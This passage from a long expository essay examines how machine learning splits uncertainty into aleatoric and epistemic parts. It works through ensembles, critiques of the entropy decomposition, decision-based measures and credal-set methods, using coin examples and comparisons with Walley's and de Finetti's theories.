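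The aleatoric part is the variance of the outcome for a known θ, averaged over θ, and the epistemic part is the variance of the average prediction as θ varies. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 1/4 for each of the three coins. The epistemic part is the variance of θ, which is 0 for the fair coin, 1/12 for the untested coin and 1/4 for the trick coin.

De Finetti could accept the variance version without believing in θ, because a person's prices for one head and for two heads determine it. The entropy version also depends only on her opinions about tosses, but computing it requires more than two prices.

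### Ensembles and approximate posteriors

A neural network may have millions of parameters, called weights, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior over them. Ordinary training selects a single set of weights. The resulting network outputs a probability for each label, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much those probabilities would differ with other plausible weights.

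Researchers approximate the posterior in several ways. In a *Bayesian neural network*, each weight has a probability distribution, often a bell curve, and training adjusts the distributions. With *dropout*, researchers run one network many times on the same input, switching off random parts each time. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) tests such methods on pulse recordings from light sensors. For a numerical prediction, it uses the mean and variance that each run produces. The average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate.

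An *ensemble* is a group of networks that researchers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. They treat the networks as if they were a sample from the posterior, so disagreement between them counts as epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues compare this to asking several doctors for a diagnosis. The doctors may all be unsure, or each may be sure of a different disease. With two networks that give probabilities for the same event, the figures in bits are:

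| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) starts from the same entropy formula, but uses an approximation to make the epistemic part practical to compute for large language models.

How much the networks disagree depends on the training method as well as the data. Heiss and colleagues note that some experts recommend giving each network its own random resample of the training set, which increases disagreement, while others recommend giving every network the full set. The learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the starting weights also affect disagreement, but practitioners usually choose them without considering this.

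In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) calculates the variance of an ensemble's predictions exactly for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and training ends at one that depends on the random starting weights. The variance is proportional to α², where α is the scale of those starting weights, so doubling α quadruples the estimate of epistemic uncertainty without any change in the data. In Young's experiments with 60 parameters and 20 examples, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

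Heiss and colleagues try to correct for this after training. Their method has one constant that makes each network's probabilities more or less extreme, and another that scales the disagreement between networks. They choose the values that give the best predictions on held-out data. On six text-classification tasks, this reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods. Choosing the constants this way makes the size of the disagreement less arbitrary. However, held-out data from the same source as the training set can't show whether the networks disagree enough about unfamiliar inputs.

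### Training one network to report its own ignorance

*Evidential deep learning* trains one network, instead of an ensemble, to output a whole distribution over θ. For a coin, the network might output a narrow distribution around 1/2 if the data show that the coin is fair, and a flat one if there are hardly any data. This is difficult to train because the training examples contain only outcomes, which don't show how wide the distribution should be.

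If the designers score the network's average prediction, a flat distribution over θ and one concentrated at 1/2 get the same score, because both give heads a probability of 1/2. Training therefore does not favour either. If the designers instead calculate the score for each θ and average the scores, the two distributions get different scores. When half the tosses land heads, the average logarithmic loss is 1 bit for the distribution concentrated at 1/2 and about 1.44 bits for the flat one. Training then favours a distribution with no spread, even after only two tosses.

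Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward a faithful distribution of this kind. Designers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, but the width then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Young also criticises a widely used method from 2020 because its formula makes the epistemic estimate decay with more data. Observing this decay in a test is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

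### Does greater ignorance give a larger number?

The three coins give reason to doubt the entropy measure. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails seems to know more than someone who knows nothing about it, yet the measured epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit for the trick coin and only 0.28 bits for the untested one. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to this kind of result in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They tested the entropy measures against axioms and found several incoherencies, and their computer vision experiments supported the criticism.

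Alamri and colleagues discuss three of the axioms. The first requires the uniform distribution over θ to have the greatest uncertainty, which the trick coin contradicts. The second requires total uncertainty to rise when the distribution over θ spreads out, but the total is 1 bit for all three coins. The third requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when the distribution moves without changing shape. If θ is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85, the mutual information is about 0.043 bits, but it falls to about 0.039 bits if the distribution moves to between 0.3 and 0.7. The variance version meets this requirement, since both distributions have the same variance.

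Alamri and colleagues reply that the axioms are modelling choices, not requirements for every measure. Mutual information is large when the possible models give predictions far from their average, and the trick coin's two possibilities are as far from theirs as possible. This reply is convincing if the aim is to measure how much a prediction could improve. One toss of the trick coin removes all the uncertainty about the next toss, whereas unlimited tosses of the untested coin remove 0.28 bits on average. But someone who wants to measure ignorance itself has good reason to be dissatisfied.

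The amount of epistemic uncertainty also depends on the prior. The person who earlier assigned probability 1/3 to each of the chances 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.13 bits, less than half the figure for a uniform prior. If she chose those three values only to simplify the arithmetic, she knows no more about the coin than someone with a uniform prior. Some researchers therefore prefer to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions.

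### Several quantities under one label

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for at least three quantities:

- how much the entropy of the prediction would fall if the program received unlimited data;
- the entropy of the distribution over the model's parameters;
- the expected information gain.

Uncertainty about a model's weights can be very different from uncertainty about the outcome. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the predictions, so the weights can be very uncertain even when the outcome is not uncertain at all. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can likewise mean the entropy of the prediction after unlimited data, the randomness in the source of the training data, the randomness in the source of the test data, or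 the expected entropy in the standard formula.

Their most important claim is that the information gain only estimates the long-run fall in entropy, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the untested coin is fair, and a person with a uniform prior has seen it land heads once. The entropy of her prediction is 0.92 bits, and under the formula 0.20 bits of this are epistemic. But if she keeps tossing the coin, her probability of heads will settle at 1/2 and the entropy will rise to 1 bit, an increase of 0.08 bits instead of the estimated fall of 0.20.

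Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with a fair coin and with continuous data, giving a Bayesian model between 1 and 1,000 observations. The information gain estimated the long-run change poorly when the model had few observations, which is when it had the most to learn. The estimate improved with more data. They suggest that assuming all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate in some earlier experiments.

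A Bayesian can answer that the 0.20 bits is an average over all the coins the person considers possible, weighted by her own probabilities, and need not be right for each coin. By those probabilities, she cannot make a better estimate. De Finetti would probably have accepted this, since it makes the information gain her expectation of how her own opinion will change. But if her opinion is badly wrong, the number can be quite far from the actual change. Bickford Smith and colleagues think the information gain remains useful for choosing the next example to label, because in their simulations it tracked what the model would learn from a single observation more closely than it tracked the long-run change.

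### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with a calculation that starts from a decision. Someone has to choose an action a, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost if the unknown quantity turns out to be z. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action:

h(p) = min E[ℓ(a, z)],

where the minimum is over actions and the average is over the person's probabilities p. If the action is to announce a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, h is the entropy. De Finetti's quadratic penalty fits the scheme, since the penalty a person expects when she announces her probability p is p(1 − p), the variance.

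The reducible part is the expected fall in h after m new observations:

h(now) − E[h(after m observations)].

To calculate it, one must specify a loss function, a learning method, and a policy for collecting data. The method can be non-Bayesian, and m can be finite. The table shows this calculation for the untested coin, using a uniform prior and the person's own expectations about future tosses.

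| Decision about the next toss | Expected loss now | After one toss | After unlimited tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a probability, with a squared penalty | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Announce a probability, with a logarithmic penalty (bits) | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.721 |
| Guess heads or tails, losing 1 if wrong | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The first toss gives two-thirds of the possible benefit to someone who only has to guess, but one-third to someone facing the squared penalty. A single figure for the coin's epistemic uncertainty would not show this difference.

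Future data are unknown, so researchers have to simulate them from the model or some other approximation, and the model's mistakes carry over into the calculation. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of data, because errors are likely to grow over longer horizons. They also stress that deciding whether to trust a model requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes, because the model's uncertainty does not show whether it is trustworthy.

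Alamri and colleagues build such a comparison into their formula. For the logarithmic loss, they add a *grounding* term to the standard aleatoric and epistemic terms. It is the distance between the average prediction and the true probabilities. In the earlier example of a person who is certain that a coin is fair when its chance of heads is 0.7, her epistemic uncertainty is 0 and her aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, but the grounding term is about 0.13 bits. This term correctly reflects her error, but only someone who already knew the true chance could calculate it.

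### When more of the same data does not help

A program might have to predict the trick coin but receive only tosses of the fair coin as training data. Learning whether the trick coin has two heads or two tails would remove all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. But no amount of this training data would reduce it, although one toss of the trick coin would remove it. Young uses a similar construction to prove that the standard measure conflicts with the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data.

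The obvious reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar qualification, saying that theory guarantees the reduction only with a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data that cover the possible inputs well. Young accepts that most practitioners would give this reply, but points out that their procedures often assume more of the same data will reduce the uncertainty. For example, they test an estimator by checking that its estimates fall as the training set grows, or respond to a high estimate by collecting more data from the same source.

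Young would therefore divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part that more of the same data can remove, and an epistemic part that only a different kind of data can remove. The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training toss in a thousand came from the trick coin, more tosses would eventually remove the uncertainty, but there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 came from it.

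An ensemble may fail to detect such uncertainty. Young changed the trick coin so that it lands on its favoured side with probability 0.9, which makes the true epistemic uncertainty about 0.53 bits. Eight small networks were then trained on the whole range of such problems, in half of which the coin favours heads. The ensemble's estimate fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The best prediction for a coin that is equally likely to favour either side is 1/2, and well-trained networks all learn to give this same prediction, even though the side the coin favours is still unknown. A true sample from the posterior would have contained equal numbers of networks predicting 0.9 and 0.1, and would have given the correct estimate of about 0.53 bits.

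The experiment is weaker evidence against ordinary ensembles, whose networks all learn from one dataset and may still disagree about unfamiliar inputs. But in Young's linear case, that disagreement depended on the scale of the starting weights.

New data can create epistemic uncertainty. This happens in White's painted coin, the earlier example of dilation, if the woman gives the proposition X a probability of 1/2. Before the toss, knowing whether X is true would not help her predict heads, so the epistemic part of her uncertainty about heads, relative to X, is 0. Once she sees the coin land with "X" facing up, she knows that it landed heads exactly if X is true. Learning whether X is true would now tell her how the coin landed, so the epistemic part is 1 bit. Young proves that a sensor has the same effect if it reports only whether two independent random bits match.

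### Can the two estimates be separated?

Total entropy alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as the coin example shows. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) confirms this in a controlled test with three classes, where the true aleatoric uncertainty is known at every point. At one point, the label is close to an even three-way draw. At another, far from the first, the input fully determines the label. The model's predictive entropy is at its maximum at both points.

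The two estimates often rise and fall together, so splitting the total may not solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) compared them in several models and found a rank correlation of up to 0.91, where 1 would mean that both estimates rank the cases identically. It also cites a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues that found high correlations for most methods in computer vision.

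A correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not prove that the estimates are wrong, because the true quantities may be correlated too. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* observes that noisy examples tend to be less well represented in the training data, so noisier inputs may also have higher epistemic uncertainty. In wildfire forecasting, many cases are easy to predict because they fall in low-risk seasons, and both kinds of uncertainty are low.

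The formula also limits the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates to 1 bit when a prediction has two possible outcomes. If the aleatoric estimate is 0.9 bits, the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.1 bits, however little the program has learned.

Other experiments have found almost no correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimated both for 2,878 detections in a video-tracking dataset. The correlation between them was 0.048, and its absolute value was below 0.1 for every other combination of dataset and model. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.48 with a measure of error. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 with the smallest version of the detection model to 0.24 with the largest.

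This shows that the two estimates can carry different information, but not that the epistemic one measures how much the program would learn from more data. The epistemic estimate falls as the model gets larger, which suggests that it reflects the limits of the model class. The standard formulas ignore those limits.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the usual correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates to deriving both from the same predictive distribution. Its method gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The target for epistemic uncertainty is prediction error that the model could still reduce, and the target for aleatoric uncertainty is persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks with ambiguous labels, this substantially reduced the correlation without making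 the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity that came from the annotators or the texts, and the epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data. These results are better evidence of separation than a low correlation alone, because they compare each estimate with something outside the model. However, the method needs data that show which labels are ambiguous.

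### Defending the distinction

According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound and that the failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what can change in the set-up, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the class of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly says that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge, and compares the dispute to the one between Bayesians and frequentists.

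The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Young distinguishes uncertainties by the kind of data that would remove them, and Bickford Smith and colleagues require a policy for collecting data. Alamri and colleagues keep both terms, provided researchers say which resource they would increase. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post, goes further and recommends a spectrum of uncertainties suited to practical tasks, because popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

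In simple cases, the standard estimates behave as the definitions predict when new data come from the same source as the old. As tosses of the untested coin accumulated, the epistemic part fell from 0.28 bits to almost zero, while the aleatoric part did not fall. Young's objection concerns questions that data from the same source cannot settle, so this result does not answer it. The defence therefore justifies distinguishing reducible from irreducible uncertainty, but it does not justify reporting an epistemic figure for a prediction without stating the prior, the class of models and the further data that the figure assumes.

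## Sets of probabilities in machine learning

To avoid relying on a single prior, some researchers use several priors or several trained models and have the program output a credal set (a set of probability distributions) instead of a single distribution. They take the idea from Walley, but many interpret the set differently than he does.

With two possible labels, a credal set is an interval for the probability of one of them. With three, it is a region inside a triangle, like the set of opinions about de Cooman's journey. In both cases, a single distribution is a point.

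### How a program produces a set

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, start from Bayesian neural networks. Their method has six steps.

1. Choose several priors for the weights, such as bell curves centred on negative, zero and positive values.
2. Choose one or more likelihoods, which for a classifier means one or more network designs.
3. Combine every prior with every likelihood by Bayes' rule. Each pair gives a posterior, which a computer can only approximate.
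4. For a new input, calculate a predictive distribution from each posterior. The predicted credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.
5. Calculate the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the entropies of the distributions.
6. Report a set of outputs that has a probability of at least 90%, say, under every distribution in the credal set. To get one, find a 90% region for each distribution from step 4 and join the regions together.

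A coin that has landed heads in seven of ten tosses can serve as a simple example in place of the network. Take two priors from the family used earlier for belief inertia, each with a stubbornness of 4, whose initial probabilities of heads are 1/4 and 3/4. After the ten tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are (1 + 7)/14 ≈ 0.57 and (3 + 7)/14 ≈ 0.71. Mixtures of the priors give every value in between, so the predicted set is the interval from 0.57 to 0.71. Before any tosses, the interval was 0.25 to 0.75, and after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it would be 0.698 to 0.700.

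Caprio and colleagues think that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough, but five of each would mean training 25 Bayesian networks. In their image experiments, they used four networks of one design that differed only in their random seeds. The resulting set is much like an ordinary ensemble without the averaging of predictions, so its size may depend on training choices as well as on the data, as Young found for ensembles.

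In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs less computation. They attach five small prediction modules to one language model and take the lowest and highest of the five probabilities as the ends of an interval. For the review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", the modules might give probabilities between 0.45 and 0.70 that the writer liked the service.

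Other researchers do not use priors. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) first find the model that makes the training data most probable, then keep every model that makes the data at least α times as probable as the best one does. Suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten. The best model gives heads a probability of 0.6. With α = 0.9, the models kept give heads probabilities from 0.53 to 0.67, and with α = 0.8, from 0.49 to 0.70.

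Nobody can search every possible neural network, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. They stop training its members at different points, so that some fit the data nearly as well as the best model and others only just pass the threshold. Each member initially assigns almost all its probability to one label, and every label is favoured by at least one member. The set therefore represents complete ignorance at first and narrows during training.

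A later method needs only one trained network. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, count the training examples that resemble the new input, giving closer ones more weight. If e is the total weight and p̂ the weighted proportions of the labels, the program keeps every distribution p for which

D(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e,

where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from p̂. It then takes the lowest and highest probability of each label. The table shows the interval for a label that makes up 60% of the weight, with α = 0.9.

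| Weight of similar examples | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.593 | 0.607 |

An input unlike anything in the training data gets a wide interval, even if the network's ordinary output is confident.

### From the size of the set to a number

Caprio and colleagues take the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric uncertainty and the gap between the highest and the lowest as the epistemic uncertainty:

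upper entropy = lower entropy + (upper entropy − lower entropy).

The idea is that more information would reduce the set to one distribution, whose entropy would be at least the lower entropy. For two labels, the width of the interval, b − a, is a simpler measure. The table compares the two measures, with entropies in bits.

| Interval [a, b] | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Difference | Width |
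|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| [0.8, 1] | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entropy difference is larger for [0.8, 1] than for [0.1, 0.9], although the second interval is four times as wide. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain that entropy changes fastest near 0 and 1, so an interval near either end covers a large range of entropies. The difference measures uncertainty about how random the outcome is, whereas the width measures uncertainty about its probability. Someone who has to guess the label can easily choose one given [0.8, 1], but not given [0.4, 0.6].

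The lower entropy is also a strange measure of randomness. For [0, 1] it is 0, although a program in complete ignorance has no grounds for ruling out randomness. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound. They propose a different split for two labels:

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

The left-hand side is the highest probability of error for someone who makes the safer of the two guesses, and min(a, 1 − b) is the lowest. For [0.4, 0.6] the total is 0.6, of which 0.2 is epistemic. For [0.8, 1] the total is 0.2, and all of it is epistemic.

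They tested the measures on nine standard datasets, using random forests of 100 decision trees to produce the intervals. The program could decline to answer a given share of cases, starting with the most uncertain. If a measure is useful, accuracy on the remaining cases should rise as the program declines more cases. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, most of the measures did well, including the width. Only the entropy difference and an aleatoric measure calculated as upper entropy minus width did clearly worse.

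This is good evidence against using the entropy difference to decide when to abstain. It is weaker evidence that the width measures epistemic uncertainty, because the aleatoric measure min(a, 1 − b) also did well. A program should abstain on hard cases whatever makes them hard, so the test does not show whether more data would reduce the uncertainty.

The method of Caprio and colleagues has a further difficulty because it computes entropies only for the individual networks, not for their mixtures. Suppose two networks give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the computed difference between the highest and lowest entropy is 0. But the set also contains their equal mixture, which gives the label a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the true difference is 0.53 bits. Caprio and colleagues prove that the true difference exceeds the computed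 one by at most the logarithm of the number of networks, here 1 bit. In their experiments they report the computed difference and follow its trend, which could hide the kind of disagreement that the method should detect.

The results of those experiments are mixed. As the researchers added more noise to photographs, their method's average estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.145 to 0.176, and its average estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.066 to 0.102. The aleatoric estimate from an averaged ensemble fell, which Caprio and colleagues consider a mistake. But when they rescaled handwritten digits increasingly severely, their method's epistemic estimate fell from 0.196 to 0.121, although the images were becoming less like the training data.

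### Why volume fails with many labels

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, show that volume is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when there are two labels, but not when there are more. With two labels, the volume is the width of an interval, and with three it is the area of a region in the triangle. Suppose a program that has to label a picture as a cat, a dog or a car has ruled out the car but has no information about whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. Its credal set is one edge of the triangle, which has no area, so by this measure it has no epistemic uncertainty.

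Measuring flat sets by their length instead can make the measure rise when the program rules out possibilities. A triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.05, but its base alone has a length of 1. The measure would therefore rise from 0.05 to 1 if the program ruled out everything except the base. Sale and colleagues also consider converting flat sets into sets of full dimension, but this fails similar tests.

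With many labels, volume also becomes extremely sensitive to where the set's boundary lies. If a designer shrinks a credal set by 5% in every direction, it keeps 95% of its volume with two labels, 63% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. Sale and colleagues point out that designers usually draw these boundaries somewhat arbitrarily, so two designers who made nearly the same choices could report very different amounts of uncertainty.

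The *generalised Hartley measure*, which Hüllermeier and colleagues discuss, handles the cat-and-dog example better. It gives each group of labels A a weight m(A), the part of the group's lower probability that does not come from smaller groups inside it, and adds up m(A) log₂|A| over all groups, where |A| is the number of labels in A. The program gives "cat or dog" a lower probability of 1 and each label alone a lower probability of 0, so the pair has a weight of 1 and the measure is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Complete ignorance about three labels would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With only two possible labels, the measure equals the width.

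### What the set means

For Walley, an interval of 0.53 to 0.67 for a coin landing heads means that someone will pay up to €0.53 for a ticket that pays €1 on heads, and will sell one for €0.67 or more. By the envelope theorem, her prices correspond to a set of probability distributions. Walley's theory does not assume that there is a true distribution, so her set cannot be wrong for leaving it out, though she can still be incoherent or careless with her evidence.

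In much of machine learning, the interval is instead a region that should contain the true distribution. If the coin is fair, the interval from 0.53 to 0.67 is wrong because it excludes 0.5, while the interval from 0.49 to 0.70 is right. Löhr and colleagues therefore judge their 2025 method by its *coverage*, the proportion of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains it, so they also measure how narrow the sets are. Lowering α makes the sets wider and generally increases coverage, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) confirms on three datasets.

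Researchers can rarely check coverage directly, because most training examples have a single label rather than a known distribution over labels. Löhr and colleagues use datasets that supply a reference distribution, such as one in which annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. De Finetti could accept a version of this test, because people can observe the proportion of annotators who choose an answer and can bet on it. He would not need to call that proportion a true probability.

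The 2026 method also requires a true distribution, because Löhr and colleagues justify their sets as confidence regions for it. Their theoretical support is a result about large samples, so it is weakest when the program has few similar examples, which is when the set matters most.

Caprio and colleagues assume that every problem has an exact ideal model, though nobody may know precisely what it is. Walley discussed this assumption as the "dogma of ideal precision", and it resembles de Finetti and Savage's comparison of an opinion to an unmeasured triangle. The first four steps of the method would also make sense for Walley, who applies Bayes' rule to each member of a set too. But the method's guarantee that the correct output lies in the reported region with a probability of at least 90% holds only if the ideal model is in the set. Caprio and colleagues admit that this is either a strong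 assumption or very hard to verify.

They do test how often the region contains the actual outcome. In simulated car races, their 90% regions contained a car's whole predicted path 91% of the time, compared with 64% for an averaged ensemble. But joining several regions tends to produce a wider one, so some of the improvement comes from less precise predictions. For single time steps, the regions contained the car's position 99% of the time, well above the 90% target.

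Mukherjee and colleagues' intervals do not depend on either reading. They use the variance across the five modules as epistemic uncertainty and train a separate output to predict disagreement among annotators. For restaurant reviews, with the smallest of their language models, the variance had a correlation of 0.25 with the program's errors, and the predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown". Such correlations can show that the numbers are useful, but not that the true probability lies in the interval or that anyone should use its endpoints as betting rates.

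### Is imprecision the same as epistemic uncertainty?

Caprio and colleagues warn against confusing epistemic uncertainty with epistemic probability. They say a single distribution can capture epistemic probability, but they measure epistemic uncertainty by the spread of a set of probabilities. This suggests that the closest concept to epistemic uncertainty in Walley's theory is imprecision, the gap between the upper and lower probabilities, rather than epistemic probability.

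This view has much in its favor. Imprecision and epistemic uncertainty both measure how much information is missing, and neither indicates which way to bet. Both are 0 for the tested coin, and both shrink with more tosses of the untested coin. The table compares the interval width in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (s = 2) with the mutual information for a uniform prior.

| Tosses seen | Imprecision | Mutual information (bits) |
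|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.28 |
| One head | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |

Imprecision also avoids one of the oddities of mutual information, that it is higher for the trick coin than for the untested one. Someone who starts with no view about either coin has an interval for heads of 0 to 1 in both cases.

But imprecision can have little to do with missing data. In the earlier rain-ticket questionnaire, more questions would have narrowed the woman's interval without teaching her anything about the weather. In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, adding a sixth module could widen the interval even if the data stayed the same, but could never narrow it. Conflict between sources can also keep an interval wide, as with the two witnesses who disagreed about a coin's bias, and more reports from the same sources may not narrow it.

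Both Walley's imprecision and epistemic uncertainty can grow when someone learns something. In White's example of the painted coin, the imprecision grew through dilation, and the mutual information rose too, from 0 to 1 bit. Surprising data can also increase both. Suppose engineers put the probability that a part fails between 0.01 and 0.05, with a stubbornness between 1 and 10, and then see five failures in ten trials. Their interval becomes 0.26 to 0.46, five times as wide as before. A Bayesian who started at 0.03 with a stubbornness of 10 would also become less sure of the failure rate, and her variance for it would rise from about 0.003 to 0.009.

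A more important difference is that epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be reducible with more information, whereas a probability interval may not narrow. Someone who starts with every possible prior keeps the greatest possible imprecision however much data she sees, which is called belief inertia.

Conversely, someone with precise probabilities can still have plenty to learn. A person with a uniform prior for the untested coin gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2, but expects to revise it after a few tosses. Her single prior represents uncertainty about the coin, though it leaves out doubts about the prior itself. Caprio and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a single Bayesian network cannot capture epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that choosing one prior assumes perfect knowledge of the right prior.

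Imprecision is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty than a probability of heads is, but it is not the same quantity. A person's expectations about how her probability will change match the definition of epistemic uncertainty better than imprecision does, and both de Finetti's theory and Walley's allow such expectations.

### The case for set-based models

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), Manchingal, Bradley, Fabio Cuzzolin and colleagues call for a general shift to sets of probabilities and related tools. They want a program to start from ignorance and use its data only to reduce that ignorance. In their example, most people would say the probability of drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards is 1/52, but that assumes a standard pack, and an unfamiliar one might have duplicates, jokers or missing cards. A Bayesian has to spread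 a total probability of 1 over the possibilities even when she knows almost nothing about them. Manchingal and colleagues argue that the resulting posterior can look much the same whether she has weak evidence or none.

One of their preferred models is the *random-set network*, the subject of Manchingal's thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning*. The network can assign weight to groups of labels as well as to single labels. If it gives 0.5 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to "cat or dog", the probability of a cat lies between 0.5 and 0.9. With ten labels there are 1,013 groups of two or more, so the designers keep only a small number, such as 20, based on which labels the network represents as similar.

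Manchingal and colleagues compare four set-based models with two Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The set-based models were generally better at detecting images from outside the collection. They were also highly accurate, and their confidence matched how often they were right. On images selected to fool classifiers, a conventional network was very confident in its wrong answers, while a set-based one was less confident. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the random-set network's predictions had clearly higher entropy for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

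These results support the models more than the argument about ignorance. To calculate accuracy and calibration, researchers must first reduce each set to a single distribution. In the example above, splitting the shared 0.4 equally gives 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A better score for this distribution may show that training with sets produces better networks, but it does not show that the set contains the truth or that anyone needs the set after training. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted measure for comparing such predictions, that most of their methods lack coverage guarantees, and that nobody knows whether the methods will scale to the largest models.

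A Bayesian can reply that a distribution over possible packs already represents ignorance. Suppose she thinks a pack is equally likely to be standard or to consist of 52 copies of one card, which is equally likely to be any card. Her probability of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52, as it would be for a standard pack. If she draws the ace of spades and puts it back, her probability of drawing it again rises to about 0.51, whereas for a pack she knew to be standard it would stay at 1/52. Manchingal and colleagues concede that such *hierarchical* models, which put probabilities on probabilities, can represent epistemic uncertainty and may answer some of their objections. Their remaining objection is that these models require a great deal of computation for large problems.

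Daniel Lassiter argued for hierarchical models over credal sets in a 2020 article. He objected that someone who starts with a set containing every prior cannot learn, and that any smaller set is arbitrary. Caprio and colleagues reply that all inference needs assumptions. For example, someone who analyses a coin toss considers heads and tails, but ignores the possibility that the coin will disappear down a crack in the floor. Caprio and colleagues add that hierarchical models inherit the problems with uniform priors, such as the cube factory example.

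Their answer justifies using a limited set, but a Bayesian can defend a single prior in the same way. A set makes the conclusions less sensitive to the choice of prior, but its predictions are vaguer and often take more computation. Whether a set is worth using depends on how much the conclusions vary between reasonable priors. With seven heads in ten tosses, the two priors used earlier gave results that differed by 0.14, but after 1,000 tosses the difference was only 0.002.

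## What each notion is used for

Someone who has to act now needs to know how probable the possible outcomes are, and degrees of belief give those probabilities. If she can find out more before acting, she also needs to know how much those probabilities might change. Epistemic uncertainty is an attempt to measure this.

### Choosing with a probability

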